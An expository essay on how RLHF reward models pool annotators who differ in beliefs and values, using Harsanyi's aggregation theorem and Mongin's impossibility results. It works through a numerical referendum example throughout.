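# Ex ante and ex post Pareto conditions for reward models that pool annotators with different beliefs and values

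## Annotators, reward models and choice under uncertainty

A reward model is a function that assigns a single score to each response to a prompt. Developers of large language models fit it to many thousands of comparisons. For each comparison, a person called an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers then train the language model toward responses that score well. Annotators often disagree, sometimes about facts (what will happen to a person who follows this advice?) and sometimes about values (would that be a good thing?). The single score for each response must cover both kinds of disagreement.

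One might at least ask that a reward model's score be higher for one response than another if every annotator prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto principle, and it has two versions when outcomes are uncertain. The *ex ante* version concerns what people prefer before they know how things will turn out, and the *ex post* version concerns what they prefer once they know. Economists have long argued about how the two fit together, starting from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Their results apply to any system that turns many people's preferences into one ranking.

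### From labels to scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and then usually to imitate good answers that people have written. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is trained using people's comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Each item of training data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label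 recording which response the annotator preferred.

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))]

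Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developers look for the function r that makes the collected labels as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the average log probability of the labels over the dataset. Each label pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's. The push is strong when the current scores get the pair wrong, and close to zero when they already get it right by a wide margin.

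The function r is usually a language model too. Developers take a pretrained model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They use r because it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

Two properties of the formula matter for what follows. First, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Second, r depends on the prompt and the response but not on the annotator, so if two annotators label the same pair, both labels are treated as evidence about the same score difference.

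*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this pooling as a separate step. Annotators rank outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, fit a reward model to the result, and use it to tune the language model. For a single pair of outputs, developers might keep either the majority's choice alone or the share of annotators who preferred each output. A developer who skips the explicit vote and trains on every label separately still pools the annotators, because the reward model has to fit all their labels with one score difference between the two outputs.

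In the last step the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, learns to produce responses with a higher expected score. The usual objective is

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π, π₀)

where y is a response that the policy π produces to prompt x, π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two differ in the responses they make likely, and τ sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, the policy may drift toward responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. A popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons directly and needs no separate reward model. Coyne extends almost all of the analysis to it.

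The expected value in that objective is an average over prompts and the policy's possible responses, not over what might happen after somebody takes the advice. If a forecast of those outcomes enters the process at all, it enters when the annotator judges the responses, and nobody can separate it from the annotator's values once the label is in the dataset.

How much weight unanimous labels deserve depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers can then freely overrule a unanimous panel. Annotators may instead supply *evidence*, about facts or about what their community thinks, and their unanimity is then only as reliable as their information. Or they may have some *authority* to settle the matter, as representatives of a wider public. The Pareto principles fit this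 third role most naturally, because the annotators' agreement is then itself a reason for the system to behave as they prefer.

An annotator's label can also differ from their preference. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists habit, fatigue and strategic answering among the reasons people's choices can fail to reveal what they want. The theorems of welfare economics take preferences as given, so they describe the favourable case in which every annotator labels sincerely and carefully.

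### How far developers still use human labels

Preference data now comes from other methods as well as human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarises, a model compares two samples under a written list of principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. Cost is a strong reason to use synthetic data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one, including the text itself, at one to two cents. They trained three open models on each kind of data at equal budgets and used another language model to judge the results. On general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at a budget of $13,000, while synthetic data delivered most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. On summarisation,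 human data did not catch up at any budget they tried.

The large developers still use human labels. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes post-training as often including synthetic data generated from specifications or constitutions, with human feedback still central. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training toward the values in a written constitution and says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for its Gemini models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific. It lists synthetic data and data from vendors and experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for comparison labels.

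The proportions are hard to establish from outside. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. It also argues that some criticisms of RLHF apply to Constitutional AI. This seems right at least for pooling, because the people who write the principles can disagree about facts and values, as annotators do.

### Prospects, beliefs and utilities

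An annotator who compares two pieces of advice is choosing under uncertainty. Decision theory has a standard vocabulary for such choices, which goes back to Leonard Savage's 1954 work. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses it to study how a society might combine its members' opinions.

A *state* is a full description of the facts that are uncertain when the annotator judges. An *outcome* is what happens once somebody has followed a response and the state is known. A *prospect* is an option whose outcome depends on the state, so formally it is a function from states to outcomes. A response with uncertain effects is a prospect.

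Each person brings two things to the comparison. A *belief* is the person's set of probabilities over the states, and a *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the person's own values. Write pᵢ(s) for the probability that person i gives to state s, uᵢ for the same person's utility, and a(s) for the outcome of prospect a in state s. The *subjective expected utility* of the prospect is the average of the person's utilities over the states, with the person's own probabilities as weights:

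Vᵢ(a) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(a(s))

Person i prefers a to b exactly when Vᵢ(a) is larger than Vᵢ(b), so a sincere label reveals only the sign of Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(b). Very different pairs of belief and utility can produce the same sign.

A person's preferences don't fix the scale or zero point of their utilities. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten and adding three leaves that person's preferences among prospects unchanged. So a utility of 1 for one annotator can't yet be compared with a utility of 1 for another. Adding them requires a decision about how much each person's utilities count, which is made by choosing the weights in a pooled utility.

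### Two Pareto principles and a criterion

*Ex ante Pareto* requires the pooled ranking to put prospect a above prospect b if everyone prefers a to b by their own beliefs and values. *Ex post Pareto* requires the pooled ranking to put one outcome above another in a given state if everyone prefers it in that state. Beliefs play no part in the second principle because it compares outcomes within a fixed state. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) uses slightly stronger versions of both principles, which also cover cases where some people strictly prefer an option and the rest are indifferent.

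The *ex post criterion* asks for a good deal more than ex post Pareto. It scores every outcome with one fixed pooled utility U, which goes up when the individuals' utilities go up, and then averages those scores with one pooled belief q:

W(a) = Σₛ q(s) · U(a(s))

The simplest choice of U is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with the same weights in every state. Since U does not change with the state, the criterion gives a *state-independent ranking*, meaning that if one outcome ranks above another in one state, it does so in all of them. Mongin and Pivato distinguish between principle and criterion in a footnote. They point out that a criterion also determines who must be rational. The ex post criterion requires the group itself to have a coherent belief and a coherent utility. The ex ante criterion requires the individuals to be coherent and then applies ex ante Pareto to their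 expected utilities, so the group need not have a belief of its own.

A reader who blurs the two may come away thinking that the Pareto principles contradict each other. They never do, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that a gives every person a better outcome than b in every state, so that uᵢ(a(s)) − uᵢ(b(s)) is positive for all i and all s. Then

Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(b) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) · [uᵢ(a(s)) − uᵢ(b(s))] > 0

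for every person, whatever their probabilities, because an average of positive numbers is positive. An option that is better for everyone in every state is thus better for everyone in expectation, even if no two of them believe the same things. There can be no pair of prospects on which everybody favours a in each state and everybody favours b beforehand.

The converse does not hold. People may all prefer one option to another beforehand while disagreeing, state by state, about which outcome is better. Ex ante Pareto then requires a ranking of the pair and ex post Pareto does not, so the two conditions still do not contradict each other. When Mongin and Pivato call the ex ante and ex post *criteria* generally incompatible, they mean the conflict that arises when ex ante Pareto is combined with one fixed set of weights and one belief for the whole group.

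### A referendum or a compromise

A small numerical example illustrates these definitions. A user asks a chatbot how a community should handle a long dispute between a Yes side and a No side. Response A advises settling it with a binding referendum, and Response B advises keeping the present compromise. Two annotators, Ann and Ben, compare the responses.

Ann and Ben don't know which side would win a vote, so there are two states. Response A leads to a Yes win in one state and a No win in the other, and response B leads to the compromise in both. Ann values a Yes win at 1, the compromise at 0 and a No win at −5. Ben values a No win at 1, the compromise at 0 and a Yes win at −5. Each thinks their own side has a 90% chance of winning.

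| | Yes would win | No would win |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ben's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ann's utility from A (referendum) | 1 | −5 |
| Ben's utility from A (referendum) | −5 | 1 |
| Ann's and Ben's utility from B (compromise) | 0 | 0 |

The utilities come from Gilboa and colleagues' example of a duel between two gentlemen who are each at least 85% sure of winning. With these utilities, a person prefers the contest to the status quo whenever they are more than five sixths (about 83%) confident in their own side, as Ann and Ben both are.

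The referendum is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 to Ann and 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 to Ben. The compromise is worth 0 to each of them, so both label response A as better.

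## Harsanyi's theorem: what follows when everyone shares the same beliefs

Suppose Ann and Ben came to agree about which side would win the referendum but still disagreed about which side ought to win. A pooled ranking that respects unanimity and treats risk consistently would then have to rank options by a weighted sum of their utilities. This is the aggregation theorem of Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

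### The premises

The theorem is about *lotteries*, which are prospects with known probabilities. Two people comparing the same pair of lotteries may want different things, but they use the same probabilities for the outcomes. Economists call this setting "risk" and reserve "uncertainty" for situations in which people must rely on their own probabilities (Mongin and Pivato, 2015, *Social Preference and Social Welfare Under Risk and Uncertainty*).

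Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

1. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking obeys them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

The third premise is the stronger form of ex ante Pareto. The other two rest on four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The first two are that any two lotteries can be compared and that these comparisons are transitive. The third, independence, is that mixing the same chance of another lottery into both options does not change which is better. The fourth, continuity, is that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could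 never be outweighed. Someone whose ranking obeys all four axioms behaves as if they gave each outcome a number and always chose the lottery with the higher average.

From these premises it follows that the group's utility for any outcome x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + b

with positive weights that stay the same across all lotteries. The constant b makes no difference to the ranking. None of the premises mentions adding one person's utility to another's, which is why the result surprised people.

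### Why it has to be a sum

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. A Yes win is the point (1, −5), a No win is (−5, 1) and the compromise is (0, 0). A lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line between their points, because each person's expected utility is a probability-weighted average of their utilities from the two outcomes. The lotteries over all three outcomes fill the triangle with these three points as corners.

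Now think of the group's utility as a height above each point of the triangle. If two lotteries share a point, Ann is indifferent between them and so is Ben. By the Pareto premise the group is indifferent as well, so each point has exactly one height. The group also maximises expected utility, which means that a lottery halfway between two others has a height halfway between theirs. A surface with this property everywhere is flat, and the equation of a flat surface is

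height = w_A × (Ann's utility) + w_B × (Ben's utility) + b

The weights are the surface's slopes. A step to the right makes Ann better off and leaves Ben as well off as before, so the surface must rise in that direction and Ann's weight must be positive. Ben's weight must also be positive, because a step upward makes him better off and leaves Ann as well off as before.

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove the general case for any number of people. For every pair of options, they record how much each individual and the group gain or lose in moving from one to the other. Pareto forbids some combinations of gains and losses, such as a loss for the group when no individual loses. The combinations that do occur form a flat space through zero that contains none of the forbidden ones. A plane therefore separates the two sets, and its coefficients give the weights.

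Their paper also shows that the possible signs of the weights depend on the exact Pareto condition. If the condition covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, some weights may be negative. If it covers only cases where everyone strictly prefers one option, the weights can't be negative but some can be zero, so a pooled ranking that copied Ann and ignored Ben would satisfy it. That result also requires at least one pair of options that everyone strictly ranks the same way. Two annotators with exactly opposed utilities never strictly agree on any pair, so a pooled ranking that had to respect only their strict agreements could be based on something neither of them cares about.

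According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption that different people's outcomes can be freely recombined. That assumption fails for Ann and Ben, since no result of the referendum gives both of them what they most want. Later proofs don't need the assumption, and neither does the triangle argument.

### Ann and Ben with one shared belief

Suppose Ann and Ben now agree that Yes would win with probability p. The referendum is then worth 6p − 5 to Ann and 1 − 6p to Ben, and the compromise is still worth 0 to both.

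| Agreed chance of a Yes win | Referendum's value to Ann | Referendum's value to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.4 | 0.4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −4.4 | −4 |

With equal weights, the referendum scores −4 whatever the odds, and the compromise ranks higher. Unequal weights give a better check that the ex ante and ex post calculations agree. If Ann has a weight of 2, Ben has a weight of 1, and p is 0.9, the ex ante calculation adds their weighted expected utilities, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 4.4 = −3.6. The ex post calculation first scores each result, which gives 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 if Yes wins and 2 × (−5) + 1 = −9 if No wins. It then averages those scores by probability, which gives 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−9) = −3.6.

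The two routes always agree when the belief is shared, because they add the same terms in a different order:

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ p(s) · uᵢ(a(s)) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(a(s))

The step requires everyone to share the same p. If each person had their own pᵢ, we could not move the probabilities outside the inner sum.

If the two annotators had these utilities and shared a belief about the odds, they could not both have preferred response A. Each wants the referendum only when more than five sixths sure that their own side will win, and no single p can make both of them that sure. With a shared belief, they can agree only on the compromise, which both prefer for any p between one sixth and five sixths.

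### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi saw the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of people's welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such". The utilities in the theorem come from choices between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason why numbers that describe a person's attitude to risk should also measure how well their life is going.

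Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with an example. Suppose welfare comes in units and everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Everyone is then cautious, preferring five units for certain to an even chance of ten or nothing. A group that follows the theorem with equal weights adds up the square roots, so it ranks two people with five units each (a total of about 4.47) above one person with ten and another with none (about 3.16). A classical utilitarian adds up the welfare itself and ranks the two outcomes equally.

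John Weymark, another economist, raised the related worry that a preference is only an ordering, which many different sets of numbers can describe. Economists choose the numbers for which averaging works because they are convenient. Other numbers would describe people's preferences equally well, but the group's formula would no longer be a plain weighted sum, so on this view the sum comes from the choice of numbers.

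Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer both objections by starting from a utilitarian whom Sen would recognise. This observer ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, on a scale that owes nothing to lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's own conditions. The observer's ranking of riskless outcomes now has two descriptions: the sum of welfare and, by the theorem, a weighted sum of lottery-based utilities. Some increasing function of total welfare must therefore equal a sum of functions of each person's welfare:

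f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ)

where zᵢ is person i's welfare. If people's welfare levels can vary independently and the functions are continuous, only straight lines satisfy this equation. Each person's lottery-based utility is then their welfare, give or take a choice of zero and unit. It follows that anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare too.

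The argument depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. That assumption is false in the square-root example, because the two distributions tie in total welfare and no choice of weights makes every such tie also a tie in the weighted sum of square roots. So a utilitarian who thinks people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare has to give up either expected utility for the group or the Pareto principle for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that people have serious reasons for rejecting one or the other, including Peter Diamond's objection about fair chances. Those are objections to the theorem's premises, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply still seems successful against the separate charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

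Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory nobody had settled what it would mean for one gain in welfare to be twice another, so Sen had no independent scale to appeal to. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow Greaves's comparison with boxes in a warehouse. Anyone can see which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to the sides, the faces or the volume until somebody picks a measure, as Harsanyi did for welfare.

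This debate has limited bearing on reward models, because a model can respect unanimous preferences without measuring welfare. The welfare reading matters to a developer who wants to claim that the pooled score measures how much good a response does. That claim faces a further difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators usually judge whether an output meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than how it affects their own welfare. For instance, people might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories and still think on reflection that it shouldn't write them.

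### The theorem leaves the weights open

In the last row of the table, where Yes has a 90% chance, Ann gains 0.4 from the referendum relative to the compromise and Ben loses 4.4. The referendum beats the compromise if Ann's weight is more than eleven times Ben's and loses if it is less, and Harsanyi's premises allow either ranking.

Requiring equal weights doesn't help until someone has fixed the units of utility. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by twelve changes none of Ann's preferences, but it raises the equally weighted sum from −4 to 12 × 0.4 − 4.4 = 0.4, so the referendum now wins. Greaves concedes to the critics that the theorem supports at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, recall Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had proved the result for one set of preferences at a time, so a different set might come with different weights.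 Mongin later proved versions in which the weights are the same for every set, but these still need a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's.

Comparison labels can't supply that standard, because Ann's labels are the same before and after the multiplication by twelve. Noise in the labels can't supply it either. On the Bradley–Terry model, a strong preference produces more consistent labels than a weak one, but consistency also depends on how reliably a person picks what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general form of the model that represents this reliability as β and makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Developers can estimate only the product of β and expected utility from the labels, so they can't distinguish an annotator with strong preferences who labels carelessly from one with mild preferences who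 labels with care. They can assume that β is the same for everyone, but that assumption then determines the weights.

### How writers on AI have used the theorem

Several writers have used Harsanyi's result to argue that an AI system serving many people should have one pooled objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize this idea, give the usual argument that if the AI system and all the humans obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system respects unanimity, then its utility function must be a sum of theirs with fixed weights.

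*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes an early and forceful version of this argument. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want on reflection. The post warns that any method other than adding up utilities can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every person. Adding an extra term for equality, for example, carries this risk.

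The post assumes only that the AI follows strict unanimous preferences, and derives from this that the AI must be indifferent whenever everyone else is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI can't strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't strictly prefer A to B either.

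All of this assumes shared probabilities. When a commenter on the post raised subjective uncertainty, the author replied that the AI could form better estimates than anyone else, and that the unanimity condition could refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did.

Later papers state the premise more explicitly. Critch and Russell (2017) start from it in *Servant of Many Masters*, where they present Harsanyi's theorem as a result about people with a common prior (the same initial probabilities). They show that the theorem fails without one and prove a replacement in which the weights shift as evidence comes in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the requirement of common beliefs in a footnote to their summary of the argument, but their main criticisms concern other issues.

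Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to reinforcement learning. The paper deliberately uses only the indifference version of Pareto. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, Pitis wants the group to be free to go against the sociopath, which requires giving the sociopath's preferences a negative weight. Pitis also warns that the theorem implicitly assumes agreed, "objective" probabilities and fails when people use their own. Much like the LessWrong post, Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's preferences with a single set of probabilities, such as the AI system's, even if the resulting preferences differ from the ones people reveal.

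This lets the theorem apply, but it counts the preferences annotators would have under the shared belief instead of the ones they reported. Ann and Ben both labelled the referendum as better. With a belief of 50%, both would prefer the compromise, so a system built this way goes against the label they both gave. That may well be right if the system's estimate is good, but the developer can no longer defend the pooled objective by saying that it never overrides what all the annotators said they preferred.

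### Randomness in sampling and uncertainty about the world

One source of chance in these systems has agreed probabilities, namely the language model's sampling of its responses. A policy that gives response A 70% of the time and response B otherwise is a lottery over the two, and the developers can read the 70% off the model. In Critch and Russell's framework, the people whom the agent serves all know its policy, including how it randomises, but may disagree about how the environment works. Mongin and Pivato's work on twofold uncertainty likewise separates an objective source of uncertainty from a subjective one.

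Harsanyi's theorem covers the sampling. For this purpose, treat each response as if it were a final outcome and let an annotator's utility for it be Vᵢ, the subjective expected utility that already contains their private forecast. Ann's value for the policy is then 0.7 × V(A) + 0.3 × V(B), with Ann's own V, and Ben's has the same form with the same 0.7. If the pooled score is also averaged over samples and respects unanimity, it must be a weighted sum of the Vᵢ. The reward term in the usual training objective is such an average. (The KL penalty is not, because it depends on the whole distribution of responses, so the theorem applies to the reward term alone.)

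With the original beliefs, this makes the referendum worth 0.4 times Ann's weight plus 0.4 times Ben's. The score is positive for any positive weights, as it must be to match the unanimous labels. But the theorem does not show that this score is the average of one fixed group utility under one group belief, and when beliefs differ, the score generally cannot be written that way.

People usually have no agreed probabilities for what happens after somebody follows the advice. There are exceptions, since people who disagree about whether a drug is worth taking may all accept the rate of side effects found in a large trial. But there is no such figure for a referendum that hasn't been held, and Ann and Ben could both know the model's exact sampling probabilities and still disagree just as much about who would win.

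## Why differing beliefs and values cannot be pooled into one rational ranking

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considers an insurer who consults a panel of experts about which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer does not know how to elicit probabilities, so the experts only rank the versions. Mongin asks whether the insurer can form a ranking that respects the experts' unanimous preferences and, like each expert's own ranking, obeys expected utility theory. A developer with a dataset of comparison labels is in much the same position. If the experts share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem shows that the insurer can rank the versions by a weighted sum of the experts' utilities. If they differ in both beliefs and values, the insurer usually has to copy one expert and ignore the others.

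### Two impossibility theorems

The first result of this kind comes from Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They studied procedures that take in everyone's beliefs and values and produce a belief and a set of values for the group, which then maximises expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

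1. The group's belief depends only on the individuals' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on the individuals' values.
3. The procedure for beliefs respects unanimity.
4. The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another available one.

Only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs, in which the group always takes its probabilities from the same person, meets all four. Averaging fails for Ann and Ben. Their average forecast is 50% and their average utility is −2 for either side's victory, so the group keeps the compromise although both prefer the referendum.

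Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns a procedure that has to work for every possible panel. It does not rule out that a developer's actual panel is an easy one, or that a different method could succeed by letting the group's belief depend on people's values too. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) rules out most of these possibilities. Its theorem is about whether, for a single panel with fixed beliefs and utilities, any group belief and group utility would satisfy a Pareto condition on prospects, however the group arrives at them.

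The answer depends on the exact Pareto condition. The table gives Mongin's results for two people whose beliefs differ and whose utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed. (Utilities are equivalent if a change of zero and unit turns one person's into the other's.)

| Condition | Requirement | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent, so is the group | Copying one person's belief and utility, or copying the belief and reversing the utility |
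| Pareto weak preference | If everyone finds a at least as good as b, so does the group | Copying one person's belief and utility |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers a to b, so does the group | Copying one person's belief and utility |
| Strict Pareto | If everyone finds a at least as good as b and someone strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it | Nothing |

The third row is ex ante Pareto as defined earlier. The last row is a contradiction because strict Pareto also rules out dictatorship. Suppose the group copies Ann. Ann is indifferent between the compromise and a lottery that gives the Yes side its way with a known chance of 5/6 and the No side its way otherwise, since 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0. The same lottery is worth −4 to Ben, so he prefers the compromise. Strict Pareto then requires the group to prefer the compromise too, but a group that copies Ann is indifferent.

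For three or more people, Mongin needs stronger assumptions about how they differ. If nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant, then under the first three conditions the group must adopt one person's belief. If nobody's belief is a weighted combination of the others', the group must adopt one person's utility, possibly reversed under Pareto indifference. When both assumptions hold, a single person determines both the group's belief and its utility. Under strict Pareto, the assumption about utilities implies that everyone has the same belief, and the assumption about beliefs implies that everyone's utilities are equivalent or exactly opposed.

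### The proof

The triangle argument for Harsanyi's theorem still works if each person's subjective expected utility replaces the expected utility they get from a lottery with agreed odds. It needs some way of mixing prospects. Mongin provides one by allowing outcomes to be lotteries with agreed odds, so that a coin toss can mix any two prospects. The group's value W must then be a flat surface over the individuals' values:

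W(a) = w₁V₁(a) + w₂V₂(a) + b

Now pick one outcome, such as the compromise, and set everyone's utility for it to zero, including the group's. A prospect that yields the compromise in every state is worth zero to all, so b is zero. Next consider a prospect that yields some outcome x in state s and the compromise in every other state. Every term except the one for state s disappears, which leaves

p₀(s)u₀(x) = w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(x)

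for every state and every outcome, where p₀ and u₀ are the group's belief and utility.

We can write each side as a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. On the left, each row is the same list of group utilities multiplied by the probability of that row's state. All the rows are therefore multiples of one list, which means the table has rank one. The right side is the sum of two such tables. It has rank two if the beliefs differ, the utilities are not proportional and both weights are non-zero. (Two different beliefs can't be proportional to each other, since the probabilities in each add up to one.) Equal tables have the same rank, so at least one of those three conditions must fail.

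The table below shows Ann and Ben's right side with a weight of 1 each. It omits the compromise column, which contains only zeros.

| | Yes side gets its way | No side gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| Yes would win a vote | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4 |
| No would win a vote | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 | 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 |

Either side could get its way in either state, for instance if a legislature imposed the result without a vote. The referendum gives the Yes side its way in the first state and the No side its way in the second, so it scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and beats the compromise. But the second row is not a multiple of the first, so no single belief and utility could produce these four numbers.

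### When pooling does work

The equation also shows the exceptions. If everyone has the same belief p, the right side becomes p(s) × [w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x)], which is Harsanyi's case. If everyone has the same utility u, it becomes [w₁p₁(s) + w₂p₂(s)] × u(x), and the group's belief is a weighted average of the individual beliefs, which statisticians call linear pooling. For example, suppose Ben adopted Ann's values but kept his 10% forecast for Yes. The referendum would be worth 0.4 to Ann and −4.4 to Ben, which averages −2. A single person with those values and a 50% forecast would also value it at 6 × 0.5 − 5 = −2.

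If the two people's values are exactly opposed, so that u₂ = −u₁, the right side is [w₁p₁(s) − w₂p₂(s)] × u₁(x), which still has rank one. With weights of 2 and 1 and forecasts of 60% and 50%, the group takes the first person's values and a forecast of 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 70%, which is more extreme than either person's. This satisfies all the Pareto conditions, but it would be hard to defend as a way of forming beliefs.

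The remaining exception for two people is to give one of them zero weight, which makes the other a dictator. In a larger panel with independent utilities, Mongin's proof gives wᵢ(p₀ − pᵢ) = 0 for each person i, so everyone with a non-zero weight has exactly the group's belief. The group can therefore pool the values of people who share one belief, but it has to give everyone else zero weight, however close their forecasts are to that belief.

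Mongin's 1995 paper also notes that non-trivial solutions may exist without the independence assumptions, and adding a third annotator is enough to produce one. Suppose that Cara thinks each side has a 50% chance and values a Yes win at 3, the compromise at 0 and a No win at −1. If Ann and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Cara has a weight of 4, the two rows of the table become (6.4, −6.4) and (1.6, −1.6), which are proportional. The group then behaves like a person who is not on the panel, who thinks Yes has an 80% chance and values a Yes win at 8 and a No win at −8. All three annotators count, and even strict Pareto holds. But with Ann and Ben at 1 each, 4 is the only positive weight for Cara that makes the group coherent, and it is difficult to see why her claim to influence should depend on that requirement.

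### How far the group must lean toward one person

Exact dictatorship may sound like an artefact of demanding that the group respect every conceivable unanimous preference. The referendum alone already requires something close to it. Let w be Ann's weight and 1 − w Ben's, and let p be the group's probability that Yes would win. A Yes win is then worth 6w − 5 to the group and a No win 1 − 6w. The group's value for the referendum is

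p(6w − 5) + (1 − p)(1 − 6w) = 3(2p − 1)(2w − 1) − 2

so the group prefers it to the compromise only if

(2p − 1)(2w − 1) > 2/3

Each factor lies between −1 and 1, so both must be above 2/3 or both below −2/3. This requires p and w to be both above 5/6 or both below 1/6, but meeting those limits is not sufficient. If the group accepts Ann's forecast of 90%, Ann's weight w must exceed 11/12. If p and w are equal and favor Ann, both must exceed about 91%. A group that is neutral on either facts or values assigns the referendum a value of −2, whatever its position on the other. Combining one person's forecast with the other's values lowers the value further, to −3.92 when p is 0.9 and w is 0.1.

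The conflict can also arise without overconfidence or the attraction of a fight. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014), in *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity*, describe a father who can pay either for a three-year degree for each of his two children, Alice and Bob, or for an eight-year doctorate for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child values an option by the years of study they would get, and thinks the other has a two-thirds chance of doing better. The doctorate is therefore worth 8/3 to each child and the shorter degree 3, and both prefer the shorter degrees. A father who weights the children equally prefers the doctorate whatever he believes about the test, because he values it at 4 and the two degrees at 3.

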